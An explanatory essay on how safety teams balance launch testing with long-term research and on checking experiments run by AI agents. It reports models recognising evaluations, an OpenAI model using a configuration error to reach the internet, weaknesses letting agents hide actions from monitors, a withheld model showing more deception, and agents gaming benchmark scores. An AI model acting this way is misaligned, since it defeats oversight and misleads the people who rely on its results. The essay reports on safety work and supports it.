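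Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, slightly more than its successor did at its worst. With 100 scenarios, a gap of two or three points has a margin of error of about eight points, so this comparison is weak evidence. A second set of 50 scenarios supports the conclusion much better. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those, while the new model misbehaved in only a few percent, even with the patterns suppressed.

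In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, the new model brought up the possibility of a test without prompting 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model already had this ability near the start of post-training, and that training made it pay more attention to the distinction. The project on test awareness, in which a model sorts transcripts, would therefore probably have missed the change.

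Anthropic released the model despite the discovery. It argued that the model had behaved consistently in training, tests and trial use, and that many of its less obvious test scenarios had never made the model suspicious. It treated the finding mainly as an urgent reason to make future tests more realistic.

### Why tie research to launches

Researchers who work on a launch get the newest model first, which helps because some behaviour, such as recognising tests, is hard to study in older models. Company researchers also have the snapshots from early in training, and nobody could have seen the patterns grow without them.

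The work also feeds into a real decision, and other people see it immediately. A reader commenting on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted 65 pages on alignment in the system card, or 44% of the document. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* used the card to tell a wider audience that the model might only be pretending to be aligned. If the interpretability team had aimed for a conference instead, readers would have seen the model's good alignment scores months before learning of the reason to doubt them.

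A release date also favours simple methods that a team can try in an afternoon, such as steering a model with a pattern taken from two contrasting prompts. Anthropic believes its study was the first to examine a leading model's internals before release. A team without a release date might have spent the weeks of that study improving its autoencoder.

Repeated launches allow comparisons that a single project can't provide. Because Anthropic had run the same audits on its earlier models, it could tell whether a result of 0% was an improvement and, if so, how large an improvement it was.

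### Short windows and interrupted projects

The UK AI Security Institute got access to a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and the system card with the institute's findings came out the same month. The institute therefore had at most eight nights to run experiments. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, also sent preliminary findings. Anthropic acknowledges that both groups worked on fairly short notice. They tested early snapshots, but Anthropic found no significant differences between these and the model it released.

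Eight nights are enough to detect a gap as large as 16.6% versus 3.5%, because a tester can run thousands of conversations at once. A short window is a bigger problem when the first result raises a new question. Apollo found that the model engaged in strategic deception in 0% of cases on its tasks, compared with up to 12% for other models. But the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, so Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the 0% result. To find out, Apollo would have had to design and check new scenarios, then run everything again.

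Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had short testing windows. The Washington Post in July 2024 and the Financial Times in April 2025 reported that it had shortened its safety testing. The number of days is only a rough guide to quality, because automated tests can start during training and run in parallel. A more useful measure would be how many times a tester could see a result, change the test and try again before the company decided whether to launch.

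Deadlines also lead teams to settle on their methods early. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers suppressed patterns during the automated audits, they used 50 scenarios, a slightly older version of the audit and no realism filter, and they chose the strength of the suppression by trial and error. Anthropic doesn't attribute these choices to the schedule, but they are the shortcuts one would expect from a team with a release date. They make the suppression results harder to compare with the main results.

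The strongest reason to keep some people off launch work is that safety tests become less useful as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmless answers to 99.29% of single harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, up from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4. With scores this high, the test can still detect a decline but has little room to show improvement. Building a harder test takes longer than a launch allows, so somebody has to do it between launches.

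### Dividing a team's time

Suppose a company has ten safety researchers and releases a model every two months, and each release needs five of them for the three weeks before launch. The launches take 90 of the team's 520 person-weeks a year, or 17%, but how much long-term research the team can do depends on who does the launch work.

| Arrangement | Share of the team's time spent on launches | Longest uninterrupted stretch for research |
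|---|---|---|
| All ten join every launch | 35% | Under 6 weeks |
| Two groups of five take turns | 17% | About 14 weeks |
| The same five do every launch | 17% | Under 6 weeks for them, no interruptions for the others |

Taking turns on launch work gives everyone time for a 12-week project, and still leaves about 12 weeks if a launch slips by two. A permanent launch team frees the other five from all launch work, but those five may lose touch with what the company needs to know. The launch team would also have less than six weeks at a time to replace worn-out tests. Taking turns seems better for a team of this size. A company that can't spare half the team should at least name in advance the people it won't call on.

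Teams can easily slip into the arrangement in the first row, because the last weeks before a release feel urgent to everyone and there is always one more check to run. This arrangement doubles the burden of every launch, and a researcher on a 12-week project would face at least two interruptions.

A company can also do more of the work between launches. Anthropic organizes part of the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 around what the new model changes in the company's most recent Risk Report, so it can update an existing argument about risk instead of writing a new one against a deadline.

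### Thresholds for release

Most leading AI companies have published policies that connect test results to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies call for halting development and deployment if safeguards are too weak for the risks. They also state when models are tested, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards.

The Sonnet 4.5 card shows why safety teams seldom stop a launch, even when they formally have the power to. Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities are "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly on one, Anthropic can be confident that it lacks the ability, but if it does well, the test can't rule the ability out. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, the stricter of its two sets of protections, but couldn't rule this out either. It therefore applied those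 protections as a precaution and released the model.

The results therefore determined the safeguards but didn't change the launch date. A threshold can delay a launch only when a model reaches a level for which the company doesn't have safeguards ready, so building safeguards early is the work most likely to keep a launch on schedule.

Some launches also need less testing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than earlier ones. That meant either at least four times the effective computing power in training, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing, or six months of accumulated improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below this threshold. Anthropic still ran automated tests for both its current and its next level of protection, but a company in a hurry could have done much less without breaking the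 rule.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used such arguments. A threshold lets a launch go ahead unless a test raises an alarm, but a safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the argument to hold first, much like a kill criterion that says "continue only if". An unfinished test then counts against the launch instead of for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves a little in this direction by setting out the company's reasoning for the release.

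Release may also be too late to make the decision. A model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it internally. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers released models and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) adds that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The company's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes up the case for an earlier decision.

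### The delays of 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It then used teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

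The end of this pause clearly depended on safety work, since the tests led to repairs that came before the restart. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its condition. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the groups had not verified this.

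OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release but announced on 28 September that it would not go ahead. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and had shown more deception.

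This is the clearest public example of safety tests changing a release date. Beaumont calls the decision a delay and PYMNTS a cancellation. If the model is delayed, the people who tested it will be needed again in a few weeks, whereas a cancellation frees them for other work. Cancelling the release doesn't end research on the model, which is now a useful example of how alignment can get worse. Neither article gives a passing score for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a standard it had set beforehand or made a judgement after seeing the results. The company was also already under pressure over its training incidents, so the test results may not have been the only reason for the decision.

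On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model, an early stage of development, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. It is also moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up computing systems that make its models harder to steal.

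If those projects overrun as Brauer's group did, six weeks is enough for about three and a half weeks of planned work (6 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 3.5). An engineer who is new to alignment might spend most of that time settling in and looking for a question. The reassigned staff will probably achieve more on well-defined tasks, such as the new computing systems or a backlog of tests. The plan to extend the delay is sensible, but neither report defines satisfactory progress. A short list of results that Anthropic wants by January would make the decision easier to make and to check.

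Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. This may do more for its safety teams in the long run. Any tests in that period would have about ten working days, and a commercial launch date couldn't shorten them. The UK AI Security Institute had fewer working days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Delays are expensive, and Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies therefore have a reason to discount awkward results from their own researchers, though investors did not seem to mind this time, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Amodei wants the law to take part of the decision away from companies by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations. He also wants it to block the training or release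 of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such rules, a safety team could hold up a launch even when its managers wanted to go ahead.

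## Planning projects in which AI agents do the experiments

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic delegated hundreds of its safety tests to other models. AI agents can now do much more of a project. An agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes working for days.

On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he now gets a first answer to a research question "basically for free, in terms of human effort". He used to put together something clumsy himself or ask a student to run a short test, but now he needs only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of computing. In a project like this, people spend most of their time choosing questions and checking answers, so the plan has to allow time for both.

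### Where the queue forms

Suppose the three people studying test awareness spend 60 hours a week writing code for five experiments and set aside another 12 hours for checking results. A proper check takes an hour and a half, in which someone reads the code that computes the score, looks at 20 of the model's answers and reproduces the main result. Then agents take over the coding, and the team runs ten times as many experiments.

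| | People write the code | Agents write the code |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments a week | 5 | 50 |
| Hours needed to check them all | 7.5 | 75 |
| Hours available for checking | 12 | 12 |
| Results checked each week | 5 | 8 |
| Unchecked results after four weeks | 0 | 168 |

The team has ten times as many results but only 60% more checked results. If it checks eight results a week, it would need 21 weeks to clear the backlog from the first four weeks, and the project lasts only 12 weeks.

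The team could use the 60 hours it has saved to do 40 more checks a week, which would almost clear the queue. But people may not do this unless somebody plans it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

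By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting doubled. If these changes cover the same period, the number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled (0.79 × 3.1 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 4.0).

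Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets. The result is even less reassuring for a research team, because faulty software often breaks something that a user notices, while a faulty experiment may just produce a plausible number.

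### Research with a score to improve

The best evidence that agents can do safety research comes from problems that already have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten familiar problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes and got a score on three to five benchmarks. They could see each other's results and code but not the test questions.

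The agents raised the score on all ten problems. Their top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark unknown to them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would have cost about $130 by then, not counting the compute used for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour would have cost up to $1,200.

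Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing a score, so they couldn't improve it. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high.

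In another of their tests, thirty runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which they chose their own direction. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. For this kind of problem, a mentor probably contributes more by choosing good benchmarks than by suggesting methods.

### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One paper, written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and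 a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing setup when it failed. But the human authors scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or hand-picked data, and never changed course after that. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less.

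They did produce a few findings that interested the authors. One, about emergent misalignment, was that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. They plan to test newer models, so the result may soon be out of date.

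The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. The project on test awareness is somewhere in between. It has a score, but an agent told to raise that score might just learn to look for lowercase letters at the start of messages.

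Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and they needed human help with most of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed. A researcher who leaves ten such tasks running overnight can expect several to need help before morning. It would be safer to split them into shorter tasks and run only the routine ones overnight.

### Whether speed still matters

In 2024, Perez gave speed of implementation 45% of his weighting. His example of doing really well was discussing an idea one day and reporting the next whether it had worked. A commenter under his post later asked whether this still held now that anyone with an agent can run a batch of experiments quickly. The commenter thought the hard part was keeping a sense of direction and recognising the useful insights.

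The commenter is right about writing code, but Perez's 45% also covers designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did that badly, running small experiments that couldn't settle the question. Perez's wish for more results than a weekly meeting can cover is less relevant now, because anyone with a few agents has them, along with a growing backlog of results to review. A mentor choosing a fellow today should probably shift some of the 45% to driving the project's direction.

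Beginners also lose a quick way to learn, which was to run the kind of short test that Papailiopoulos used to give to a student. Programmes may have to replace it deliberately.

### Larger projects or more of them

A team that can run experiments with little effort could start more projects or do more within its current one. The second option adds less to the queue of work waiting to be checked, because experiments that share code also share most of the checking.

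Suppose the team's 50 weekly experiments are ten variants of each of five basic designs. Checking the five designs properly takes 7.5 hours, and spending five minutes on each variant adds a little over four. The total is just under 12 hours, compared with 75 for 50 unrelated experiments, so the queue disappears.

The extra variants could be other models, repeated runs or stronger baselines. The team could also study whether the model behaves differently in disguised tests, a part of the question it originally left out. Agents could handle the thousands of runs this needs, but somebody would still have to judge whether the scenarios were realistic, and that could easily use up the 12 hours.

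Running more projects makes sense when each has a fixed score and a trustworthy held-out test, as the ten problems did. Otherwise, every new project needs its own question and claim, and a person who understands both.

### What a checkpoint has to verify

A mentor could once ask the person who wrote the code why a number looked odd. Liu observes in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that someone who builds software with agents often acts more as a reviewer than a creator, and so understands the software's unusual cases only superficially. The mentor's checkpoint therefore has to cover some things the team once learned by doing the work.

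| What to verify | How the team studying test awareness could do it |
|---|---|
| The code measures what the write-up describes | One person reads the lines that divide the data and compute the score |
| A bad method would get a bad score | Shuffle the labels at random. The word counter should fall to about 50%, and if it doesn't, the code is giving away the answers |
| The best result isn't just the luckiest | Count every run, including discarded ones, and repeat the best one on new transcripts |
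| The score has no trivial explanation | Read 20 transcripts that the model sorted correctly and 20 that it didn't |

Chen and colleagues automated part of the first check. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the score. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in a way that mattered.

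Even so, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which repeating the test on new data would expose. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. Models checked for the cheating, so they may have missed some.

At that rate, a team running 50 experiments a week would have about one case of cheating a week. If it checked eight experiments at random, it would catch a given case only 16% of the time. It should first check the results that its next decision depends on, then sample the rest if it has time.

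AI reviewers can help with the queue, but using several adds less than one might expect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 expert scientists, examined reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that the humans had missed, it was correct 82% of the time. But three AI reviewers together matched only about 46% of the humans' specific criticisms, and they repeated one another far more than human reviewers did. One AI reviewer and one person would therefore be better than three AI reviewers.

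Some programmers think time should go to testing instead of review. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce much better software than any that relied on review. This supports using checks with a known answer, such as shuffling the labels, which agents can run on every experiment. Testing helps less with the research question itself, because no automatic test can establish that sorting transcripts is a good proxy for noticing a test in real use.

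In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about errors of this second kind. They argue that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. More experiments wouldn't help, because all 50 could share the same mistake, so somebody who isn't working with the agents should examine the question and the data before the team scales up.

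### Whether it gets easier to stop

When experiments are quick to run, a team learns about problems sooner. Agents might test the word counter in an afternoon instead of two days. The team can also find alternatives more easily. If a pilot takes two hours of human checking, the team can look at six in a week and get a much better idea of what it gives up by continuing its current project.

On the other hand, one more variant now costs almost nothing, so the team never has an obvious moment to quit. A spending limit may not help either, since both agents in the main experiments of Kirgis and colleagues finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. It makes more sense to limit the hours people spend checking, as in this kill criterion:

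> We will stop after 30 hours of checking results, unless the model has beaten the word counter by ten points on new transcripts. Our mentor checks the figure and decides.

The team shouldn't leave the agents to decide when to abandon an idea. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents gave up too early on their best ideas and then held on too long to weak ones. After several failed attempts to build a detector for unfamiliar data, one agent decided that no such detector was possible and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's instructions may have encouraged that leap, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no answer. A team can easily allow this in its own instructions.

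A person should also approve any decision to drop a main hypothesis, after checking how small an effect the experiment could have detected. If an agent compares the model with the word counter on 40 transcripts, the margin of error is about 19 points, so a measured gap of zero wouldn't rule out the ten-point advantage the team is looking for.
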